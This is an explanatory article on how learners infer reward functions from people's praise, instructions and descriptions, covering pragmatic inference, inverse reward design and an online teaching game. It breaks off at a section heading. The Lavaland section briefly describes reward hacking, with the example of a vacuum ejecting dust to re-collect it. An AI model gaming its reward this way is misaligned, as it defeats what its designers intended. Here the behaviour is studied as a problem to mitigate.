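# Learning rewards from natural-language feedback by pragmatic inference

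## Three ways for a learner to read what a person says

Learning rewards from natural-language feedback is a research problem on the border of machine learning and cognitive science. An artificial learner, such as a robot or software assistant, has to infer what a person wants from the praise, complaints, corrections and advice they give while using it. One way to do this is pragmatic inference, in which the learner works out what the person must want, given the words they chose. The name comes from pragmatics, the part of linguistics that studies how people convey more than their words literally mean.

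Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, imagine a household cleaning robot. Its makers can build in some skills, such as how to recharge from an outlet, but they cannot know which room an owner wants it to charge in. Suppose an owner wants it to charge in the living room. If she finds it there, she might say "Great job." If she finds it in the kitchen, she might tell it "You should have gone to the living room", or she might just complain, "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen."

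"Great job" is evaluative feedback, meaning praise or criticism of what the learner did. "You should have gone to the living room" is imperative feedback, which identifies an action, in this case one the robot should have taken. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" is descriptive feedback, a statement about what the speaker values or dislikes, regardless of what the robot did. Sumers and colleagues take this last sentence to mean that the robot should expect low reward whenever it and the owner are both in the kitchen, so it can presumably still charge there while she is at work. They add that research on human teaching generally finds descriptive feedback the most effective kind, and that most earlier learning algorithms could accept only one kind at a time.

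### Rewards, features and weights

The robot has to learn a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, standing for how much the person wants it. Most of the work in this area assumes a simple form for the rule:

R = w·φ

Here φ (phi) is a list of an option's features, with a 1 for each property that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. The list w gives the weight, or value, the person places on each property. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose the features are "in the kitchen", "in the living room" and "during dinner", and the owner's weights are −4, 3 and −2. Charging in the kitchen during dinner then scores −4 − 2 = −6, charging in the living room during dinner scores 3 − 2 = 1, and charging in the living room at night scores 3. The robot can observe the features but has to infer the owner's weights.

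Adding up weighted features limits which preferences the reward can describe. If the owner minds the robot being in the kitchen only at dinner time, no weights on these three features will capture this preference, and someone has to add a fourth feature, "in the kitchen during dinner". The same goes for "seeing you", which depends on the robot and the owner being in the same room.

The easier version of the learner's problem is a contextual bandit. Each situation is a set of available actions, and the learner picks one and receives its reward. Its choice doesn't affect the next situation. For example, the robot picks one of the free outlets each evening, and its pick doesn't affect which outlets are free the next evening.

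In a Markov decision process, actions also change the situation. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of landing in each state after each action) and a reward function, and the learner tries to maximise the total reward over many steps. Suppose the only way to the living-room outlet leads through the kitchen. A robot that looked only one step ahead would stay out of the kitchen because of the −4, but one that also counted the reward from hours of charging would go through. A contextual bandit is a Markov decision process with a single step. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses bandits to separate what the person wants from how to plan for it.

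Even without the planning, many sets of weights fit the same evidence. This is a familiar trouble for inverse reinforcement learning, the practice of inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. Words help if the learner can tell which features they bear on. Sumers, Ho and colleagues treat the sentiment of a remark, how positive or negative it is, as a noisy measurement of the weights:

sentiment = f·w + noise

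The list f marks the features that the remark targets. For praise or criticism, f covers every feature of what the learner just did. For imperative feedback, it covers the features of the action that the speaker names, and for descriptive feedback, only the features that the speaker mentions. For example, a robot charges in the kitchen during dinner, and its owner responds with a complaint of strength −10. If she says "Bad robot", the learner knows only that the weights for the kitchen and dinnertime add up to about −10, and with no prior opinion it assigns −5 to each. If she says that she dislikes the kitchen, the learner assigns all of the −10 to the kitchen.

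### One remark, read three ways

Suppose that the robot is charging in the kitchen during dinner, and the owner says "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen."

On a scalar reading, the learner turns the utterance into one number, here a negative one, and assigns it to its own behaviour. It will then do less of what it was doing. Although she said what the problem was, the learner cannot tell from the number whether it was the room, the hour, the noise or the outlet by the fridge.

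A learner that reads literally uses only the conventional meaning of the words. It lowers its weight on the kitchen but doesn't change its estimate about the hour, which the sentence doesn't mention.

In a pragmatic reading, the learner starts from the same meaning and also infers why she said this instead of something else. She could have complained about the hour or the noise but didn't, so they probably bother her less. She also could have named a room to go to but didn't, which is weak evidence that any other room will do.

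The readings also differ for instructions. Taken literally, "You should have gone to the living room" determines what to do only when the living room is available. When it is not, the literal listener in the 2022 paper by Sumers and colleagues acts at random. A pragmatic listener infers which reward weights would make the living room the best choice, which gives it some basis for choosing in a house it has never seen.

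### Praise as a number

The scalar reading has a long history in robotics. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built TAMER, a framework in which a trainer watches the learner and signals approval or disapproval with a button or a spoken "good" or "bad". The software converts the signal to a number and fits a model that predicts the number the trainer would give for each state and action. The learner then takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up future rewards, because an attentive trainer is assumed to have taken the long run into account. When the trainer is silent, the model does not change, since the trainer may have stopped watching. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, instead treat the number as an estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much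 better the action is than what the learner currently tends to do. Their algorithm, COACH, uses this estimate directly to make the action more or less likely.

The two designs make different assumptions about what praise measures, and MacGlashan and colleagues ran an experiment to test them. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking through green ones. They had heard beforehand that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and for two rounds it behaved accordingly. In the third round every dog took the same mediocre route, avoiding the green squares but going the long way round. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). Their ratings of the first step in that round depended on the dog's earlier behavior, averaging 9.8 for the bad dogs, −18.3 for the alright dogs and −10.8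 for the good dogs.

This counts against TAMER's assumption that feedback reflects the action alone, but it fits the idea of an advantage only roughly. An alright dog that repeats itself is doing neither better nor worse than usual, so its advantage is zero, yet the trainers punished it about as hard as any. The result does show that a learner given only a number cannot tell which part of its behaviour the trainer liked or what standard the trainer had in mind. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, found that people are strongly inclined to use rewards and punishments as signals to a learner who reasons about what the teacher means.

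### Why a speaker chose these words

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of that kind of reasoning. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he starts from the observation that talk is normally cooperative, and that each party expects the other to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires. He sorts these expectations into four groups of maxims. Speakers are expected to give as much information as the purpose needs and no more (quantity), to avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack evidence for (quality), to be relevant (relation), and to be clear, brief and orderly (manner).

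Listeners use these expectations to fill in what a speaker left out. In one of Grice's examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry, a driver says that she is low on gas, and a passer-by answers that there is a station around the corner. He doesn't say that the station is open, but his answer would be pointless if he thought it was closed, so the driver concludes that he believes it is open. Grice called such a conclusion a conversational implicature. Unlike a logical consequence, an implicature can be cancelled. The passer-by can add "but I don't know whether it's open" without contradicting himself.

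Goodman and Frank (2016) object in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* that Grice's maxims, which are rules of thumb, predict only the direction of an effect, whereas people's judgements come in degrees. Their Rational Speech Acts model replaces the maxims with a speaker who chooses words for their usefulness and a listener who works backwards from the words to what the speaker meant. It has three layers. In the formulas below, u is an utterance, w is a state of the world, P(w) is how likely that state was before the utterance, and ∝ means "in proportion to", so one computes the right-hand side for every option and rescales the results to add up to 1.

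Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(w) · P(w)

Speaker: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(α · U(u, w)), where U(u, w) = ln L₀(w | u) − C(u)

Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) · P(w)

The literal listener keeps the states w in which the sentence u is true, written ⟦u⟧(w) = 1. The speaker knows the true state and prefers utterances that would lead a literal listener to it, with a penalty C for long or awkward phrasing. The parameter α sets how consistently she chooses the best utterance. The pragmatic listener considers how likely this speaker would have been to say u in each state, then applies Bayes' rule to infer the state.

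### Some of the cookies

When Alice says "I ate some of the cookies," most people take her to mean that she left a few, although the sentence is also true if she ate them all. Sumers and colleagues use this example to explain the model in words, and we can add numbers to it. There are two states, "some but not all" and "all", which are equally likely at the start, and Alice can say "some" or "all". If α is 1 and the cost is zero, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and the speaker chooses each utterance in proportion to the probability that a literal listener would give to the true state after hearing it.

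"Some" is true in both states, so a literal listener who hears it gives each a probability of 0.5. "All" is true in only one, which gets probability 1. If Alice ate all the cookies, "some" scores 0.5 and "all" scores 1, so after rescaling she says "some" a third of the time and "all" two thirds of the time. If she left a few, "all" is false and she always says "some".

| | on hearing or choosing "some" | on hearing or choosing "all" |
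|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's probability that she left a few | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chance that Alice says it if she ate all | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Chance that Alice says it if she left a few | 1 | 0 |
| Pragmatic listener's probability that she left a few | 0.75 | 0 |

The 0.75 is 1 / (1 + 0.33), which compares the two ways "some" could have come about. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, get the same split of one third to two thirds for a speaker who wants to point out a blue circle and can say either "blue", which also fits a blue square, or "circle", which fits only the blue circle.

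A more careful speaker makes the inference stronger. Degen (2017) calculates in the lecture slides *Day 2* that, with α at 3, a speaker in the same position chooses the less informative word with probability 0.11 and the more informative one with probability 0.89. The pragmatic listener's probability then rises from 0.75 to 0.9.

Prior beliefs also affect the result. If Bob thought beforehand that there was an 80% chance Alice ate them all, hearing "some" lowers that to about 57% (at α = 1, with the imagined literal listener still at even odds), so he still thinks she probably ate them all. Scontras and colleagues point out that the framework allows a listener to draw the inference and remain unconvinced.

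They also show how the speaker formula corresponds to Grice's maxims. With equal priors, it factors into three parts: whether the utterance is true (Quality), how few states it fits (Quantity), and how little effort it takes to say (Manner). The basic version has no factor for Relation. Goodman and Frank add it by letting the speaker care only about some topic, so that off-topic information has no value to her.

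The inference to "not all" also depends on Alice knowing the facts. In *Knowledge and implicature*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) tested this with sentences such as "some of the letters had checks inside", varying whether the speaker had opened all the letters. A speaker who has opened only some of them cannot know that all of them had checks, so her "some" is much weaker evidence for "not all". Their model predicted how the listeners' judgements would shift.

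### Back to the kitchen

This becomes a method for learning rewards when the unknown state is the owner's weights. Suppose the robot is charging in the kitchen during dinner and considers three possibilities equally likely: the owner minds only the room, only the hour, or both. She can complain about the room, the hour, or both, and each complaint is true if she minds everything it mentions.

She complains about the kitchen. A learner that treats the complaint as a scalar can infer only that something was wrong, so all three possibilities remain and the chance that she minds the hour is 2/3. A literal listener rules out "only the hour", which leaves an even chance that she minds the hour too. A pragmatic listener assumes that a speaker who minds only the room would always make this complaint (α = 1 again), while one who minds both would make it a quarter of the time, because a complaint naming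 both is twice as informative as one naming either alone. That puts the chance that she minds the hour at 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2. If the living-room outlet is free at dinner tomorrow, the three learners will therefore differ in how much reason they have to hesitate before using it.

The 0.2 depends on the speaker model. If the extra effort of the longer complaint halves its appeal, she would complain only of the kitchen a third of the time when she minds both, and the figure rises to 0.25. If she says whichever annoyance comes to mind first and never lists two, the right figure is 1/3, and a robot that assumes a more deliberate speaker will be too confident. This is misspecification, a mismatch between the learner's model of the person and how the person behaves, and Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that any method of this kind can suffer from it. A literal listener could not make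 this mistake, because it draws no conclusion from what she leaves out.

One remedy is for the learner to be uncertain about the speaker as well. Goodman and Frank describe an extension in which the listener infers the kind of speaker and the state of the world together. If someone says that a kettle cost a thousand dollars, the listener concludes that the speaker was probably venting about the price rather than reporting it, since almost no kettle costs that much. A robot that considered the deliberate owner and the blurting one equally likely would put the chance that the hour bothers her at about 0.27.

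Goodman and Frank report a web experiment that tested how well the model describes people. Participants spread $100 of bets over what a speaker would say, or which shape a speaker meant, and the model's predictions correlated strongly with the average bets. In most studies of harder puzzles, which require deeper rounds of "she thinks that I think", participants did no better than chance, and one later study found deeper reasoning in only about 15% of its participants. Much of this evidence comes from games in which everyone can see the few things a speaker might say. Outside such games, someone has to supply the list of alternatives, and Goodman and Frank consider it an open question where that list comes from. This is a serious gap for a kitchen robot, because everything it concludes from what its owner left unsaid depends on what she might have said.

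*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) also argues that the literal listener has no useful place in Grice's scheme, and that the "pragmatic speaker" of these models is really a naive one, who talks as if her hearer will take every word at face value. Goodman and Frank include the literal listener because without it the speaker and the listener would reason about each other forever, and the dictionary meanings of words would never enter the model. The objection has some force for conversation between people, but probably less for people talking to machines, since someone who doubts that a robot can infer what she leaves unsaid may well choose her words for a literal-minded hearer.

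The basic speaker's only aim is to make the listener believe the truth. Grice thought that purpose too narrow and wrote that his scheme should extend to "influencing or directing the actions of others". An owner who complains about the kitchen, for example, cares where the robot charges tomorrow, and cares what it believes mainly because that affects where it charges. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues therefore give the speaker a different utility, under which she picks the words that would lead the listener to take the actions she values most. Her remark then works much like a reward stated in words, which the listener should take as evidence about the reward she has in mind. Inverse reward design had already treated rewards that an engineer states in numbers this way.

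## Inverse reward design: a stated reward as evidence about the intended one

People usually write a robot's reward function with particular environments in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects dirt paths and lawns, so she writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. If the robot then encounters lava, it may drive into it, because she never considered lava and her reward function gives it an arbitrary value.

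The reward a designer writes is a proxy, which may differ from the reward she intended. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the robot should treat the proxy as evidence about the intended reward and interpret it in light of the environments she wrote it for. They assume that a designer is likely to write a proxy that leads to behaviour she wants in the training environment, where she tests the robot or imagines it working, but they don't assume the proxy is good anywhere else.

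In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a company that makes household robots. The company builds a warehouse full of mock living rooms and hires roboticists, who adjust the robot's incentives until it behaves well in all of them. The resulting reward function is good evidence about how to tidy rooms like those, but much weaker evidence about how to tidy a room that contains something the warehouse lacked.

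### The designer model

The model follows the pattern of the Rational Speech Acts speaker:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · w*·φ̃)

Here w* is the list of true weights, which the designer knows only implicitly, and w̃ is the proxy, the list of weights she writes down. The list φ̃ holds the average features of the robot's behaviour, such as how many grass cells it crosses, when it plans with w̃ in the training environment. The product w*·φ̃ is the true reward of that behaviour, and the designer is more likely to choose a proxy when this reward is higher. β sets how reliably she picks a good proxy.

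The robot sees w̃ and uses Bayes' rule to work back to the true weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of the weights w. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · w·φ′) over all the proxies the designer could have written, where φ′ is the features of the behaviour each proxy would have caused.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target. The short one crosses two cells of dirt and two of grass, and the long one crosses six cells of dirt. Each dirt cell subtracts 1 point. Each grass cell subtracts 4 points if the engineer minds the robot crossing grass, and 1 if she doesn't. She can write either number in her proxy, and the robot always takes the route that scores highest under the proxy. She writes 4, so the robot takes the long route.

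If the engineer minds grass, the long route has reward −6 and the short one −10, so with β = 1 she would write this proxy with probability 0.98. If she doesn't mind grass, the long route still has reward −6 but the short one has −4, and she would write it with probability 0.12. If the robot starts by assigning equal probability to both cases, then after seeing the proxy it should assign probability 0.89 to her minding grass.

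No route on the training map crosses lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero. The probabilities of 0.98 and 0.12 are therefore the same whether the engineer values lava at −20, 0 or 20, and seeing the proxy doesn't change the robot's belief about the value of lava.

### The normalising term

In this example, everything the robot learned about grass came from Z. The long route has no grass, so exp(β · w·φ̃) is the same for both engineers. Z differs because it depends on what each engineer could have got by writing a different proxy. An engineer who doesn't mind grass could have written a better proxy, so she is unlikely to have written this one.

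With two proxies, Z is a sum of two terms. In a realistic problem there are infinitely many proxies, and the robot has to solve a separate planning problem to find the behaviour each would cause. Z also depends on the weights under consideration, so it doesn't cancel when the robot compares two candidates. A NIPS 2017 reviewer at first thought the sum should run over true rewards, as in an ordinary use of Bayes' rule, and revised the paper's score after the authors explained.

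Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a limited sample of proxies, works out the behaviour that each causes, and adds up the results. They found that it helps to include the candidate weights w in the sample. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that this helps because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and the behaviour that is best under w supplies the largest term.

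The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all the paths the robot could take, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot plans with the proxy in the training environment, treats the resulting behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and infers her reward from those demonstrations. The better the robot assumes she is at writing rewards, the larger β is.

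### Planning with an unknown weight

On a new map, the direct route crosses two cells of lava and two of dirt, and the detour crosses seven cells of dirt. The proxy has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes it literally when planning scores the direct route at −2 and the detour at −7, and drives into the lava.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. If it thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or 20 a cell, the average is 0 and it still drives in. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that, as far as such a robot can tell, the red cells could as easily be a magic carpet that carries it to the goal. The robot can avoid the lava by planning for the worst case. At −20 a cell, the direct route scores −42, so the robot takes the detour.

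*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a learner knows the reward of every tile on a small grid except one. When the learner planned with its average estimate, it valued the route through the unknown tile at 8.0 and the route around it at 5.2, so it went through. When it subtracted two standard deviations to allow for its uncertainty, the value of the route through the tile fell to 2.7, so it went around.

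The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* samples possible weights from its posterior and chooses the path whose worst score under those samples is highest. It can look for the worst weights for the whole path or separately at each step. Doing it at each step is more cautious, and was much more robust in the paper's experiments. The suggested explanation is that the robot has only a limited sample of weights. When it takes the worst case at each step, one sample can give lava a low score and another can do the same for some other terrain, but when it takes the worst case over the whole path, a single sample has to give every terrain a low score.

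In worst-case planning, adding the same number to every option's score under one sampled set of weights can change which set counts as the worst, even though it doesn't change that set's preferences. For example, suppose one sample scores two routes at 10 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 1. If 5 is added to both scores in the first sample, the cautious robot picks the second route, but if 5 is subtracted, it picks the first. Hadfield-Menell said in the interview that this made the first attempt at cautious planning fail completely.

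The solution is to choose a reference point on which all the samples must agree. If this is the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. If it is the typical behaviour from training, the robot tries to do something similar. This worked best in the trials, probably because the test maps looked much like the training maps. Either way, a person has to choose this fallback, because the robot cannot work it out from its own uncertainty.

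### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared how often robots touched lava when they took the proxy literally and when they used inverse reward design with either approximation.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, and the experimenters drew the proxy at random. A second version imitated reward hacking, in which a system collects reward in a way that defeats its purpose, like a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so it can pick it up again. The robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, lava gave the same reading as the target on the sensor that the proxy relied on, and the same reading as grass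 on the other. A reward based on the other sensor fits the training behaviour equally well, so the cautious robot headed for the target that both sensors identified. Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in both versions, although the paper shows the results in a bar chart without giving the numbers.

Real robots rarely have a feature that marks lava, so in two harder versions the robot received only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The imagined designer valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2, and forgot that lava might exist. When the experimenters fitted a linear reward to 1,000 sample readings, inverse reward design did roughly as well as in the simple versions. When they instead trained a classifier to label every cell as dirt, grass or target and attached the rewards to the labels, all the methods did much worse.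 For the literal robot, the classifier had a good chance of labelling at least one lava cell as target. Inverse reward design had to find a linear reward that reproduced the behaviour, and estimate the uncertainty in that reward, after the classifier had distorted the readings.

The authors chose their planning method by comparing several on the side-effect and reward-hacking versions, so the results there may be somewhat inflated. No person wrote a reward in these experiments either, and one NIPS reviewer asked for a real-world problem with a human designer.

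Later work included human participants. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment and combines them into one estimate of the true reward. Hadfield-Menell describes a study in which 30 people adjusted reward weights with sliders to make a robot follow a given path, either on five grid maps one at a time or on all five at once. Working on one map at a time was faster, participants found it easier, and the resulting rewards did better on new maps. The robot in this study planned with the average of its posterior, so the study tests the inference but gives little evidence about caution.

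### Designers and speakers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their designer is directly analogous to the speaker in models of pragmatic language.

| Inverse reward design | Pragmatic inference from words |
|---|---|
| Designer | Speaker |
| True reward weights | What the speaker wants |
| Proxy reward | Utterance |
| Other proxies she could have written | Other things she could have said |
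| Training environment | Context she speaks in |
| Robot that plans with the proxy as written | Literal listener |
| Robot that infers the true weights | Pragmatic listener |

The comparison helps show when silence is informative. The owner who complained about the kitchen at dinnertime could have complained about the hour, so her silence about it suggested that the hour bothered her less. The engineer's training map had no lava, so the robot can't infer anything from her silence about it. If the map had included a shortcut across lava and her proxy had sent the robot across it, the robot would have had good reason to think she didn't mind.

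*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends the idea to many kinds of feedback. In each, a person picks from a set of options, and each option stands for some behaviour. A demonstrator chooses among all the paths they could have taken. A designer chooses among reward functions, each of which stands for the behaviour it would cause. In both cases, the probability of a choice is its exponentiated reward divided by the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all the options.

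### What words can do that numbers can't

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, replace the proxy reward with an utterance and see two benefits. Reward functions are hard to write, but almost anyone can say what they like. Words can also refer to things that aren't present, so an owner standing on a lawn can tell the robot to keep away from anything molten, and the robot no longer has to guess the weight on lava. However, the learner has to guess which situations a speaker has in mind, whereas in inverse reward design it knows which environment the designer was working with.

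Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning cannot use this. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that, under that approach, a person who describes her goals aloud is only showing the system how she would like it to talk. Her words become evidence about her goals once the learner assumes that she chose them to influence what it does later.

### The designer who makes other mistakes

The main objection to inverse reward design is that its conclusions depend on the designer model and on the set of rewards that the learner thinks possible. The lava example depends heavily on that set of rewards. The proxy gives no evidence about the lava weight, so the robot's caution comes entirely from its prior. If the robot had thought beforehand that lava could be worth only −2, 0 or 2 a cell, the worst score for the direct route would be −6, still better than −7 for the detour, and even the most cautious robot would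 drive through the lava. One NIPS reviewer asked what to do about the prior and conceded that no universal answer exists.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that the method cannot be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward. In their example, a robot sees terrain only as red, green and blue values, and probably no weighted sum of the three would capture what the designer wants. The learner can at least consider more rewards than the designer can write, because the set of possible true rewards need not match the set of proxies, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes.

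They also concede that their designer makes simple random errors, whereas real people may make the same error repeatedly. This would especially affect the divide-and-conquer method, which treats each proxy as independent evidence. An engineer who never thinks about noise will leave it out of all five proxies, and the learner will count one oversight as five pieces of evidence. Hadfield-Menell mentioned in the interview that the model also leaves out the fact that designers choose training environments partly to show what matters. Someone who fills the warehouse with glass vases probably cares about breakages, but the model doesn't use the vases' presence as evidence of this.

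*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against a set of plausible proxies, those that correlate well enough with the true reward, instead of modelling the designer. It relies on an assumption about how closely proxies track the true reward rather than one about how people write rewards, and it isn't obvious that this assumption is easier to check.

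*Inverse Reward Design* proposes testing better models of designers' errors on real people in future work. It also argues that caution is only part of the answer, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. It suggests that the key will be asking the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* later studied how a learner should choose them.

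## Free chat feedback in an object-collecting game

The Lavaland experiments used imaginary designers who expressed themselves in numbers. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers and colleagues studied real people who had to convey a set of values in ordinary sentences. They built an online two-player game in which the teacher knows what every object is worth but can only send chat messages, while the learner collects the objects without knowing their values. The researchers first had pairs of people play the game, then recruited new teachers and replaced the human learner with one of three programs.

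### The game

The learner uses the arrow keys to steer a robot around a screen with 20 coloured shapes, five in each corner. A round lasts eight seconds, long enough to reach only one corner. Each object the robot picks up adds between −10 and 10 points to the score. The learner sees only colours and shapes, while the teacher also sees the points. After each round, the teacher can type feedback for as long as they like, and then a new round starts with a new layout.

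Sumers and colleagues recruited 208 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They formed 104 pairs, and each pair played a practice level and then ten rounds. Everyone earned $1.50 plus a bonus of up to $1.00 based on the learner's score. Both partners got the same bonus, so the teacher had a reason to teach well.

In each round the learner can take any of 31 combinations of objects from one of four corners, which makes 124 options. The learner's choice does not affect the next layout, so the game is close to a contextual bandit. It requires almost no planning, so a low score mostly means that the learner has the values wrong.

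An object's colour determines whether it adds or subtracts points, and its shape determines how many. In one version, pink squares are worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3. Permuting the three colours and three shapes gives 6 × 6 = 36 versions, and each teacher got one. The layouts and points were the same for every pair, so no pair got an easier set of levels. Because the colours and shapes varied, a program trained on some pairs could not just memorise that pink is good.

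A reward with one weight for each colour and one for each shape can't represent this scheme. If squares have the values furthest from zero, being square makes a good object better and a bad one worse, so no single weight for "square" works. As with the owner who minds the robot in the kitchen only at dinner time, the solution is to give each combination its own feature, which makes nine features for three colours and three shapes.

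### What the teachers wrote

The 104 pairs produced 1,040 rounds of messages, some of them blank. Sumers and colleagues found evaluative feedback, such as "Keep it up excellent", in 63% of rounds, descriptive feedback, such as "I think Yellow is bad", in 34%, and imperative feedback, such as "Top left would have been better", in 6%. The figures add up to more than 100% because some teachers used several kinds in one round. They are estimates from a program that the researchers trained on 685 hand-labelled messages from pilot games. The program scored 0.86 on a scale where 1 means no errors.

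Most earlier systems that learned from language took commands, the kind of remark these teachers used least. The game may partly explain this. Teachers wrote after each round, and the next round had a new layout, so a command like "top left" would not help in the next round. A teacher who wanted to help with that round had to write about the objects.

Teachers tended to describe the objects at first, then switched to praise and criticism as the learner improved. Education researchers call this scaffolding, in which a teacher gives a beginner detailed help and withdraws it as the beginner gets better. In classroom studies, too, weaker students gain most from directive feedback, while stronger ones often need little more than confirmation that they were right.

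Teachers had been moving from descriptions toward remarks like "good job", but they went back to more description in round 6, a level on which learners scored poorly. This suggests that they weren't just getting tired and choosing remarks that were quicker to type. MacGlashan and colleagues had found that people rate the same action differently depending on how the learner behaved before. In this game, the learner's performance also affected the kind of remark teachers made.

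Studies that simulate the teacher cannot reveal such patterns. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), for example, generates ratings, corrections and descriptions with an expert program. The experimenters can produce as much of each kind as they want, but they get no evidence about which kind people would choose.

People outside a paid game may also give less helpful feedback. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that chatbot users' feedback often lacked the detail needed to act on it, and several participants said they struggled to put the problem into words. The teachers in the game, by contrast, could see the exact value of every object, had a small set of colours and shapes to name, and earned more if the learner understood them.

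### From a remark to a set of weights

Each remark gives the program a sentiment and a target, meaning the features that the remark is about.

The program first splits the teacher's messages at punctuation marks, so that "Good job, but yellow is bad" becomes two remarks. It then scores the sentiment of each with VADER, a word list and set of rules that Hutto and Gilbert presented in *VADER* (2014). They designed it for social media posts, and on tweets it matched the consensus of human raters better than an individual rater did. VADER's scores run from −1 to 1. Sumers and colleagues multiplied them by 30, which gave "Not a good move" a score of −10 and "Top left would have been better" a score of 17.

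The target depends on the kind of remark, which the program identifies with the same classifier used to count the teachers' messages. In this game, praise or criticism targets the objects just collected, an instruction targets everything in the named corner, and a description targets only the named colours or shapes, including synonyms such as "magenta" for pink.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly treats descriptive feedback as feedback about features, whereas other kinds mostly concern particular instances of behaviour.

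The program then updates its weights by Bayesian linear regression. This method starts with a prior belief about each weight, fits the weights to the measurements, and tracks how uncertain each one still is. Every weight starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, which puts about 95% of the probability between −10 and 10, the range that players had seen in practice. The noise in the sentiment has a variance of ½, so each remark influences the weights far more than the prior does.

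### One update by hand

Suppose there are only two features, light-blue squares and yellow circles, and the learner has just picked up one of each. The teacher's remark has a sentiment of 13, the score the program gave to "The light-blue squares are high valued."

Write s for the sentiment and f for the target. The program rescales f so that its entries add up to 1, which gives each kind of remark equal weight. Starting from the prior, the new estimate for feature i is

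wᵢ = 25 · fᵢ · s / (25 · Σf² + ½)

where Σf² is the sum of the squared entries of f.

If the remark is praise, such as "Good job", the target is one of each object, and f is (½, ½). The numerator is 25 × ½ × 13 = 162.5 and the denominator is 25 × (¼ + ¼) + ½ = 13, so both weights become 12.5.

If the remark is the description, f is (1, 0). The weight on light-blue squares becomes 25 × 13 / 25.5, or about 12.7, and the weight on yellow circles stays at 0.

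| | Light-blue squares: estimate (variance) | Yellow circles: estimate (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the remark | 0 (25) | 0 (25) |
| After "Good job" | 12.5 (13.0) | 12.5 (13.0) |
| After "The light-blue squares are high valued" | 12.7 (0.5) | 0 (25) |

After the praise, the program has a fairly precise estimate of the average of the two weights, but its uncertainty about the difference between them is unchanged. The estimates of the two weights now depend on each other, so if yellow circles turn out to be worth less than estimated, the estimate for light-blue squares goes up.

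Suppose that in the next round the learner collects only yellow circles and the teacher says "Not a good move", for a sentiment of −10. If the teacher's earlier message was the description, the learner's estimate for yellow circles falls to −9.8 and its estimate for light-blue squares stays at 12.7. If the earlier message was the praise, the estimate for yellow circles falls to −9.2 and the estimate for light-blue squares rises to 32.6, because something has to account for the earlier praise. No object in the game is worth more than 10. The learner would still pick up the right objects, but it might choose a corner with one light-blue square over a corner with several other good objects.

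The same formula spreads credit for an instruction across the objects it refers to. For example, the top-left corner might hold three light-blue squares, a pink circle and a yellow triangle, and the teacher might say, with a sentiment of 17, that this corner would have been better. The estimated value of light-blue squares then rises to 22.2, and the values of the pink circle and the yellow triangle rise to 7.4 each. The yellow triangle's increase may be a mistake, since the teacher may well have liked the corner in spite of the triangle.

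As a side effect, rescaling f makes the program treat sentiment as a measure of the target objects' average value instead of their total, so "Good job" means the same after one excellent object as after five.

The program also takes praise to mean that the collected objects are good. If a learner goes from a terrible round to a merely poor one and the teacher writes "nice, that's better", the program infers that the poor objects are good. The results of MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people do praise this kind of improvement. Sumers and colleagues present their reading as one of several theories of the teacher's mind. They mention an alternative in which the teacher responds to what the learner's choices suggest it wants, rather than to the objects it collected.

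### The literal and pragmatic learners

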